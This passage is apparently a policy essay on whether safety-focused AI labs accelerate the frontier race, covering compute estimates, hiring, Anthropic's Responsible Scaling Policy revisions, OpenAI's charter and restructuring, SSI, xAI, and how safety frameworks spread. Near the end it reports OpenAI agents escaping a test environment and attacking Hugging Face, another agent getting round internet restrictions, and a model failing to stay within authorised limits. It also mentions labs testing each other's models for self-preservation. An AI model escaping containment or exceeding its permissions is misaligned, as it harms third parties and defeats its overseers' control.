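That appears to have happened in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that rental prices for AI chips had risen about 30% by May, and that orders from OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. At those prices, a fixed budget rents about 23% less compute than before the rise. Large developers with long contracts at agreed prices are less affected than small firms that rent by the month.

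Much of the compute a newcomer rents would not have gone to its frontier rivals. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five largest frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI alone using 10% to 15%. The rest probably went to uses such as recommending social media posts and ads, generating images, and running smaller developers' models. A newcomer that outbids these users adds to frontier compute even if the world's total stays the same.

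A rough calculation shows how much Anthropic might have added in this way. Epoch AI's median estimates are that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the other four developers had 4.92 million combined. If, without Anthropic, all other users had divided its chips in proportion to what they already had, the four developers' share would depend on how many chips were running worldwide. Epoch AI estimates that number at about 16 million if installation takes three months and 12 million if it takes six.

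| Assumption | Anthropic's chips that rivals would have had | Increase in frontier compute due to Anthropic | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million chips running | 0.40 million | 15% | 1.2 months |
| 12 million chips running | 0.54 million | 12% | 1 month |
| Rivals would have had none of them | 0 | 24% | 1.9 months |

The last column converts the increase into time by assuming that frontier compute grows fourfold a year, roughly OpenAI's recent rate. At that rate, even a 24% increase brings compute growth forward by less than two months. The figures leave out the effect of Anthropic's orders on the supply of chips, rivals' responses and the exchange of ideas. They are also totals across all developers, although the best model comes from only one of them.

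Developers outside the frontier may soon have no spare compute to give up. Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. A new firm would then have to take most of its chips from other frontier developers, much as Anthropic did when it leased Colossus from SpaceXAI.

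Over several years, however, orders increase the supply. High prices give chipmakers a reason to expand, and long contracts help data-centre companies borrow money to build. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana housed about 500,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic at the end of 2025. Without Anthropic, Amazon might still have built some of that capacity for other customers, but already having a large tenant made it less risky to build.

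New orders can enlarge the supply of compute, but perhaps not fast enough for every developer to keep growing at its recent rate. Annual investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI calculates that once the frontier developers have absorbed most other compute, fourfold growth would require this investment to more than double every year, which it considers possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

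### People

Two firms can use the same knowledge at once, but not the same chip. When a researcher leaves for a new firm, the old firm loses that person's future work but keeps the code, the trained models and the colleagues who learned from the researcher. The new firm gains most of what the researcher knows. A departure can therefore slow the old firm for a while and still leave the industry with two firms that can build frontier models.

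Anthropic's founding fits this pattern. Amodei had co-led the team that developed OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and four of Anthropic's seven founders had worked on OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. Their new company trained its first version of Claude in spring 2022, about a year after its founding. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and still had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Losing such a senior group may well have delayed OpenAI by some months, but it did not cripple the company.

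Methods also spread when staff join an existing competitor. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019 and circulated a memo there in favour of building larger language models. DeepMind put more resources into such models after OpenAI launched GPT-3. If Anthropic's founders had joined Google instead of starting a company, they would have taken their knowledge with them but would not have created another buyer of chips.

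Experienced researchers are scarce, so a new firm also makes them more expensive to hire. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to researchers he wanted for Meta's laboratory and offered them enormous pay. The shortage should ease over a few years as firms train new staff and high pay attracts students to the field.

A firm's safety mission may attract people an ordinary competitor could not hire. Some of Anthropic's early staff joined because they thought working there was an unusually good way to make AI safer. If Anthropic had not existed, some of them might have worked at a university or a charity rather than at OpenAI. Those who improve Claude or build its products directly speed up the race, unlike those who do safety research.

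### The case that Anthropic's founders accelerated the field

Ellen argues that Anthropic's founders did much of the damage before they left OpenAI. His account draws heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's reporting. Amodei wanted to use all 10,000 chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer to train GPT-3, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. Amodei's group also published its scaling laws and GPT-3 results, which showed competitors what to try. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

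Hao rejects the claim that somebody else would soon have done the same. Google's leaders turned down a proposal to combine the company's computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT appeared. Meta's leaders showed little interest in very large language models before ChatGPT. According to Hao, Chinese investors also waited for ChatGPT to prove that customers would pay.

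Ellen then criticises Anthropic for competing on capability. In 2023, the company told investors it would need $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. That July, Claude could read 100,000 tokens at once, about three times as many as ChatGPT. In 2024, Anthropic released an early system that could operate a computer by itself. Ellen admits that none of these products went far beyond what other companies could do.

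His evidence is much stronger for the years at OpenAI than for Anthropic. Showing that a method works can bring every rich company into a race and might move the frontier forward by years, but GPT-3 had shown the value of scale before Anthropic existed. Anthropic's extra chips moved the frontier forward by a month or two, on the estimates above. OpenAI released ChatGPT while Anthropic held back its own chatbot, although OpenAI may have hurried because it knew former colleagues were building a competitor.

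Ellen's account still raises some doubt about premise (a). An essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, written before ChatGPT's release, pointed out that people worried about AI safety had helped to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It argued that OpenAI's creation probably started a race with DeepMind. Each of these companies made it easier for the next founders to say that the frontier would advance whether or not they joined. The premise was therefore weaker when OpenAI began in 2015 than when Anthropic did in 2021, and it is strongest in 2026, with five large developers already competing.

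The same Astral Codex Ten essay explains why a delay might not be worthwhile. If careful developers stop, the lead may pass to a company that cares less about safety. The essay asks whether one would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044. The dates are invented, and the essay allows that the true gap might be 30 years, long enough for safety research to improve greatly. A gap of two months would leave time for very little research.

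Others reply to Ellen that competition may slow AI down because rival firms split the available funding, repeat one another's secret experiments and push down prices, which leaves them less profit to spend on research. A monopoly can make larger and longer-term bets. Bell Labs, part of the American telephone monopoly, produced much of the basic technology behind modern computing and communications.

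The reply that a new firm takes a share of total spending works well for chips over a few months, when nobody can quickly obtain more. It works less well for money, because the pool of funding has grown enormously. OpenAI expected to triple its compute spending in 2026 even as Anthropic raised record sums. Competition for funds did not prevent very fast growth, though OpenAI might have spent even more without Anthropic.

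### Effects over one year and over five

Nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without OpenAI or Anthropic. Spending rose after each company began, but chips also improved and customers found more uses for AI over the same years, so the rise doesn't establish how much either company contributed. The 30% increase in chip rental prices reflects the combined demand of all buyers. Statements about what investors or founders would otherwise have done come from people with reasons to defend their choices. Tallinn says only that it isn't obvious the world would be better if he had refused to invest.

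Over one year, a new firm probably takes more from existing spending than it adds to the total. It hires experienced staff from existing developers and rents chips that others would have used, and it needs time to produce a competitive model with them. Frontier compute may rise somewhat because some of those chips would otherwise have gone to users outside the frontier, but rivals lose staff immediately.

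Over five years, a new firm probably adds more to total spending than it takes from other firms. Suppliers build more capacity, the old firms replace the people they lost, and investors and customers bring in new money. Rivals may also spend more to stay ahead. If all this raised the growth of frontier compute from 3.5-fold to fourfold a year, developers would reach in five years a level that would otherwise have taken about five and a half. That increase is only an illustration, but it suggests that a newcomer's lasting effect on growth matters more than the chips it takes at the start.

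On this evidence, premises (2) and (a) are both true of a firm like Anthropic. The frontier would have advanced without it, but probably some months later. A sixth large developer founded in 2026 would probably make less difference, because the five existing firms already spur suppliers to expand and one another to hurry. If its founders were also worried about safety, they would compete with Anthropic for the engineers and investors who care most about the same dangers. They might therefore take their largest share from Anthropic, the rival they would least want to weaken.

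## Whether safety commitments survive the need to pay for compute

A safety-focused firm attracts staff and investors partly through its promises, so it matters whether it keeps them. According to premise (3) of the case against entering, it won't, because a firm paying for compute at frontier scale can hardly afford to delay revenue or alarm investors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence (SSI) and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, all gave safety as a reason for their founding, and all made promises before their largest compute bills arrived. Four firms are a small sample, and they may make broken promises look more common than they are, because few people would remember a firm that kept an expensive promise and ran out of money.

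### OpenAI

Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donors pledged $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

That expectation lasted little more than a year. By OpenAI's account, its leaders estimated in early 2017 how much compute AGI might require and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year. They negotiated with Musk that autumn over a for-profit company, but the talks failed because he wanted majority ownership and control. Emails released during Musk's later lawsuit show that people close to OpenAI foresaw the problem in premise (3). In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI for Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's funding could not reach the scale needed to compete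 with Google. He thought a for-profit company would bring in investment, but that the investors might "exert too much pressure in the wrong directions". Musk left the board the next month. That December he told OpenAI's leaders that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

Between those two emails, in April 2018, OpenAI published a Charter with an unusual promise to leave the race at its most dangerous moment. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

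But OpenAI judges for itself which projects share its values and how close they are to AGI. It has kept competing with Anthropic, even though Axios ranked Anthropic ahead of it in June 2026. In September, Brockman said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. OpenAI does not have to apply the clause while it believes it is ahead, and applying it after falling behind would require telling its investors that it had stopped trying to win.

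OpenAI gave up its purely non-profit form first. In March 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control, saying it needed to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. The founders were right about the cost. OpenAI says it raised roughly $135 million in donations, which would pay for about one day of the compute it planned to buy in 2026. It could not have stayed near the frontier as a non-profit funded only by donations.

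OpenAI kept its cap on profits until it needed to raise tens of billions of dollars. In December 2024 the company wrote that investors at this scale required "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a $40 billion funding round the following spring, on terms that could halve the round if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. OpenAI had also planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after former employees objected and the attorneys general of California and Delaware took up the matter. The restructuring in October removed the caps, gave the non-profit a 26% stake and let it keep the power to appoint the company's directors.

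In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team, to be used over four years. The team would work on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later OpenAI dissolved it. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned and wrote that its members had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Even if OpenAI had provided all the promised compute, with capacity tripling every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total three years later.

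### Anthropic's early restraint

Anthropic's first promise was a loose one about not speeding up the race. After training Claude in spring 2022, it used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. In March 2023 it said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Dustin Moskovitz, one of its first investors, and the writer Gwern Branwen each came away from talking to Dario Amodei believing that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones. Zvi Mowshowitz had the same impression. He argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic knew people were making major life decisions on that basis and did nothing to correct them. Some employees later replied that restraint had been a priority at the time but never an explicit policy.

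The cost of compute soon made this restraint harder to maintain. In a document for investors that TechCrunch obtained in spring 2023, Anthropic predicted that companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A firm with that belief could still train strong models and delay selling them, but delayed models earn less, and Anthropic needed money to train the next one. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it advertised as better than rival models on most common tests.

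Nobody can settle how firm the early promise was, because the evidence is mainly people's memories of private conversations. The change in Anthropic's behaviour is much clearer. The investor document was a sales pitch, but it shows that within about a year of holding Claude back, the company had a commercial reason to change.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made its next promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched levels of capability with the safeguards each would require. If a model could help someone make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's parameters. If its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, it would stop until the safeguards caught up. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its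 defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

The policy worked while the safeguards were practical. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, which includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who advised on the policy and later led its rewriting, believes the filters would be much easier to evade if the RSP hadn't existed. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the work needed help from busy teams all over the company, and that the policy gave them a common goal. But Anthropic also made the security half of ASL-3 easier to meet that month. An amendment of 14 May removed the requirement to protect models against sophisticated insiders, according to the policy's published version history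 (Anthropic, 2026).

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes how Anthropic had always left itself a way out of its Responsible Scaling Policy and widened it with each major version.

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the stronger safeguards |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | In an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
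| 2.0, October 2024 | If another developer had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Unless other companies adopt those safeguards or Anthropic has a clear lead |

Version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones, including protection against theft by hostile states, into recommendations for the whole industry. Its new rule resembles the leader's behavior in Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, where a team takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

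When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. Longer laboratory studies did not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade others to act, and governments were more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest levels alone. RAND, a research organisation, had judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

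According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. Meeting the safeguard requirements by then would have meant pausing, perhaps for years, or limiting the use of models so severely that the effect was similar. He thinks that if Anthropic alone had paused while the evidence remained unclear, it would have looked like a false alarm. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered those requirements.

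Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to disclose more. It now publishes a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some that only its own staff use. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would probably have used the exception in version 2.0 to avoid keeping. They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. In April, Anthropic added a sentence confirming that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, which it could do without a policy.

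### Whether the pledge was ever binding

Critics say Anthropic broke its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. He had asked because he thought the company had already broken its earlier promise about the frontier. When someone complained in an earlier discussion that the conditions for a pause were unclear, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, accused the critic of not having read the policy and quoted its text, including the words "we commit to pause". Hubinger now says he meant only that the conditions were clear and that Anthropic could still change them.

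Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he never expected the policy to produce a long voluntary pause, and he was surprised by how few specific examples people gave of promises they had relied on. Another commenter pointed to Karnofsky's financial interest. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his household stood to gain enormously from the share sale. That is a reason to want someone else to check his arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong.

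Not all the critics want the old policy back. Habryka considers it unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks a company should face consequences for breaking promises it benefited from. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic benefited a great deal, since many people who feared AI accepted the company's growth on the understanding that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. He praises Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the pledge. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI developers, never believed in the policy and asked others not to be surprised in the same direction every time.

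The pledge changed how Anthropic worked and how outsiders treated it, but Anthropic could rewrite it at any time. Anthropic said it dropped the pledge for fear of falling behind, which would have made later compute harder to pay for. It didn't do so because it was short of cash. It held $20.28 billion at the end of 2025, according to The Indian Express, nearly three times what it had spent on compute that year.

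### What Anthropic's governance can prevent

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over that balance, and in a listed company those suing must together hold at least $2 million in shares. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The company therefore created a trust, run by people with no financial stake in Anthropic, that can elect and remove a majority of the board.

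The founders have a separate source of power in a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company owned by the seven founders holds the share, and each founder who remains has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Outside investors therefore cannot vote the founders out for putting safety before profit. The founders cannot overrule the trust alone but can with employees, who hold special voting shares mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity, thezvi reports.

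These arrangements protect the founders' freedom to keep a promise but don't require them to. The trust gained some power over safety in April 2026, when Anthropic allowed it to request outside reviews of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. It still doesn't run the company day to day, and Mowshowitz thinks it seems to protect good corporate governance more than AI safety.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a board's formal power may have little effect in a crisis. In November 2023 its non-profit board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman, but took him back five days later. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and was OpenAI's main investor and supplier of compute.

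No vote can release Anthropic from its compute contracts, but for now it can afford a long delay in selling new models. It had $131.7 billion in hand at the end of June and expects $117 billion from its November share sales. If its other costs stayed modest, it could pay the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 without earning anything. This supports Amodei's claim that new money makes his promises easier to keep. But about $450 billion falls due by the end of 2030, far more than those reserves. With the new money, Anthropic could survive for perhaps two or three years without selling new models. After that, it would need sales to pay for its contracts.

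Anthropic's budget also gives a rough indication of its priorities. In a sample week of July 2026, safety work took 6% of the company's R&D compute and 12% of the portion used for research by AI systems, The Indian Express reports. In its prospectus, Anthropic doesn't state how much it spends on safety, and it warns that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled people.

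If that week was typical of the first half of 2026, safety work used about $360 million of compute in six months. At that rate, a year of safety work would cost more than the $433 million Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. A small share of a huge budget can fund far more safety research than a large share of a small one, which supports the case for joining the race. But Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and a single week can't show whether safety's share of compute is rising or falling.

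### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded SSI a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe AI system far more capable than people. They wrote that their business model would keep safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". SSI was thus a direct attempt to avoid the problem in premise (3).

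Sutskever also gave a reason to think that SSI could afford it. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he divided recent AI history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). He expected larger models to keep improving but thought that the next great advance would need new ideas. He argued that testing an idea takes some compute, but not the largest amount in the world. He said that researchers had trained the first transformers on no more than 64 chips, and that SSI's rivals used much of their compute to serve customers.

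SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 and $2 billion in 2025. In July 2026 Nvidia bought a stake that would let SSI increase its compute tenfold within 12 months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). SSI had previously relied mainly on Google's chips, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. The companies did not disclose the price. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites figures from The Economist of $5 billion for Nvidia's investment and $8 billion for SSI's total funding. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total at $7 billion. Even $8 billion would cover less than two months of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026.

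The Nvidia deal fits only part of Sutskever's argument. He said that SSI had research worth scaling up and that a big Nvidia computer would let it do so, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). So even if finding an idea takes little compute, showing that it works in a powerful model takes a lot. Reinforcement learning experiments by Khatri and colleagues also suggest this, because some methods that looked good at small scale failed at a larger one.

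SSI's plan to avoid products may also be weakening. Sutskever told Patel that SSI might release something earlier if superintelligence took a long time, or because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI at work. The investor Gavin Baker said SSI planned to release its first model in August 2026, and rumours that month suggested the release was close. In October Singh still described the company by its "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. SSI has not clearly broken its promise, but the promise has hardly been tested, since SSI has no customers to lose. Its secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether safety keeps pace with capability.

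Musk's xAI made vaguer promises. In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and he registered xAI the same month. He argued that a truth-seeking AI would be safe because it would find humanity interesting. The company began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, shortly before it built one of the world's largest AI data centres in Memphis. A year later it missed its own deadline for finishing a safety policy. Musk had never promised to stop for a safer rival or to pause without adequate safeguards, so xAI had fewer commitments that compute costs could weaken.

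### Costs that firms accepted in 2026

Firms also gave up time and money for safety in 2026. In February, the same week it dropped the pledge to pause, Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of War to allow any lawful use of Claude, and kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The defence contract was worth at most $200 million, little for a company that took in $4.7 billion that quarter, but the label threatened Anthropic's business with other government contractors. Anthropic took that risk while its rivals stayed on good terms with the government.

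OpenAI's pauses followed an accident in July, when a swarm of its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks. It has never published the cost. Its compute spending for 2026 averages about $1.9 billion every two weeks, but only part of that compute stood idle, so the pause wasted much less than that. Formosa Deportiva reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had to be willing to "slow down or withhold further scaling" when it wasn't confident of safety.

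OpenAI stopped work again in September after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal reported that it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. Shelving a finished model probably costs more than a short pause in training, but OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had released only weeks earlier.

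An earlier promise may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to stop. Its safety framework requires safeguards during development for models whose abilities reach the "critical" level, and OpenAI placed Astra at that level for cyberattacks. But the accident also gave OpenAI strong self-interested reasons to stop. Agents that attack another company create legal and political trouble, and a developer that can't control its agents will struggle to sell them.

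Anthropic's decision to postpone pre-training its next model until at least January 2027 is a better test of its intentions. In April, Mowshowitz wrote that he would publicly admit he was wrong about the company if it paused for an extended period and gave up something important to do so. A delay of some months may be long enough, but it is harder to judge whether Anthropic is giving up something important, since OpenAI had already delayed its own training. According to thezvi, Anthropic told investors in October that a wider slowdown would have to involve the whole industry.

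Mowshowitz trusts a company that takes a stand now more than one that promises to take a stand later. The events of 2026 mostly support him. Managers who decide to pause today know what they will lose by pausing and can see what their rivals are doing. Anthropic knew neither of these things when it wrote its pledge in 2023.

### Competition, changed beliefs or weak governance

If firms had revised their promises only because they had learned more, some revisions should have made the promises harder to keep, but few did. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause, which could have made it lose its place at the frontier, and added reports and goals that are a small burden by comparison. OpenAI removed the cap on profits when it began to deter investors, but kept a Charter clause that has no effect until someone applies it. Competition would produce this pattern, and also helps explain why Anthropic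 now makes stronger safeguards depend on what its rivals do.

Beliefs also changed. OpenAI's founders came to believe in 2017 that AGI would cost far more than they had assumed, and Anthropic came to believe that its tests could not show whether a model was dangerous. Both seem to have been right. But Karnofsky writes that he never thought a responsible company should slow down alone, and that the poor prospects for regulation were already well known by February 2026. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would pause. New evidence may have persuaded Anthropic to rewrite its policy when it did, but at least some of the people responsible for the policy had never believed in pausing alone.

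Competition made the firms want to loosen their promises, and weak governance let them do it. Anthropic's leaders could rewrite their own policy, and OpenAI's board fired Altman but could not keep him out. The clearest exception is OpenAI's plan to end the non-profit's control, which it dropped under pressure from two state attorneys general, who had legal authority over the company and owned no shares in it.

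Premise (3) is therefore largely right about promises that could make a firm lose its place at the frontier, although "the need for money" explains OpenAI's decision better than Anthropic's. OpenAI changed its structure because investors would not otherwise supply enough money. Anthropic had money when it dropped its pledge, but it feared losing its position, on which its future revenue depended. The premise is too pessimistic about smaller sacrifices, which both firms made in 2026, usually after an accident or when rivals were also slowing down.

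A founder who wants a costly promise to last would have to give someone outside the firm the power to enforce it before raising the money. Investors who buy shares under such a restriction have less reason to complain when it takes effect, but they would probably pay less for the shares, which would leave the firm with less compute than its rivals. None of the four firms is known to have given an outsider the power to stop a training run.

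## Whether a leading safety-focused firm changes what rivals and governments do

A safety-focused firm that keeps only its easier promises could still make AI safer if its rivals copied them. Premise (c) in the case for entering is that a leading firm has this influence over both rivals and governments.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains an early version of the argument. The company wanted to do safety research on frontier models and put the results into real systems quickly. It planned to commit publicly to developing more capable models only if it could meet safety standards, and to let an outside organisation check. If safe AI turned out to be nearly impossible, Anthropic would collect the evidence and "sound the alarm".

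The essay doesn't explain why anyone would follow Anthropic's lead. In the note *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the essay unpersuasive, partly because it didn't discuss whether other developers would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work or how the company would deal with governments. A commenter in the forum discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* expected the strategy to end in an accelerated race.

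Amodei has since explained the missing steps in this argument, which he calls a "race to the top". In the second part of his essay on pacing, from November 2026, he writes that rivals can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them, that responsible practices attract talent and sometimes customers, and that detailed public analyses of risk improve oversight by society. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He also admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

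### How safety frameworks spread

Adopting a safety framework is the clearest practice to trace. In this document, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and the safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first such framework from a major developer.

| Developer | Framework published | Nearest international summit on AI |
|---|---|---|
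| Anthropic | September 2023 | Bletchley Park, six weeks later |
| OpenAI | December 2023, as a trial version | Bletchley Park, six weeks earlier |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Seoul, a few days later |
| Meta | February 2025 | Paris, a week later |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August | Paris, at the time of the draft |

OpenAI followed within three months and used the same basic scheme, in which greater capability triggers stronger safeguards. But it had announced in October 2023 that it was working on such a policy. At the time, the British government was asking developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Both companies were also in touch with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR had helped develop the idea and recommended it to developers in general.

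Summit pledges explain the later dates much better than Anthropic's example does. At Seoul, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks before the Paris summit. Meta and xAI had not hurried to copy Anthropic in the 17 months before that deadline, but both produced documents within about a week of it. In September 2025, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish frameworks. Since then, having a framework has been almost no evidence of whether a company is willing to follow another's example.

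But the two explanations overlap. The Seoul pledge called for danger thresholds and matching safeguards, much like those in Anthropic's policy, and officials could demand them more easily because a company was already using them. Anthropic probably made OpenAI act somewhat sooner and gave governments a model to work from, while the summits brought in the companies that had been least interested.

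Anthropic had this influence before it was a leader. In 2023 it spent less than 2% of what it probably spent on compute in 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-4 was stronger than Anthropic's models. METR had no frontier model. The spread of frameworks therefore supports the claim that examples matter, but it is weak evidence that a firm must spend as much as the leaders to set one.

Some cooperation requires a model that a rival wants to examine. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models for problems such as flattery, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. Both relaxed some safeguards for the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. A company without a competitive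 model could have tested others' products, but would have had less to offer in exchange.

### When the leader loosens its policy

Rivals can copy a firm's exceptions as well as its safety commitments. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote an exception into its framework for cases where a rival had already passed a danger threshold. Six months later, OpenAI added a similar provision to its own framework, saying that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic, or both may have reacted to the same competitors. If timing is evidence that Anthropic caused safety frameworks to spread, it is equally evidence that Anthropic's exception led to OpenAI's.

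By contrast, OpenAI kept enforcing its own rules after Anthropic's larger retreat in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI even paused training twice that year, though mainly because of accidents.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, blames AI companies for the competitive pressure they now cite. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes him telling Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. On this view, a leading firm should use its influence to get a law passed early, while it is still keeping the promise it wants others to make.

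### Rewards from recruits and customers

Amodei says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because experienced researchers are scarce. But the only evidence is his own account, and a company may become interested in a practice without adopting it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi also worries that candidates may praise a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what attracts staff.

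Customers sometimes reward a stand on principle. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand in February, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart, Atlas Daily reports. But most of the company's revenue doesn't come from people who download its app during heavy news coverage. Its growth slowed in the third quarter, when Claude had quality problems, which suggests that paying customers care more about quality than about precautions.

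### What governments did

Anthropic's record with state governments is better than its record in Washington. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws, and the Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Anthropic deserves only a little of the credit, because many governors and state attorneys general from both parties also opposed it.

That September, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before California's governor signed it, while technology trade groups lobbied against it. A developer that already published a framework could say from experience that the requirements were manageable. However, state legislators and a panel of experts appointed by the governor had done most of the work on the law, and OpenAI and Google also had frameworks by then. Nobody can say whether the bill would have failed without Anthropic. Mowshowitz also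 points out that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies can satisfy such a law with one document while working from another.

In January 2026 Amodei called for a law requiring every frontier company to be open about its safety practices, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Later that year, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Congress had not passed such a law by the end of November.

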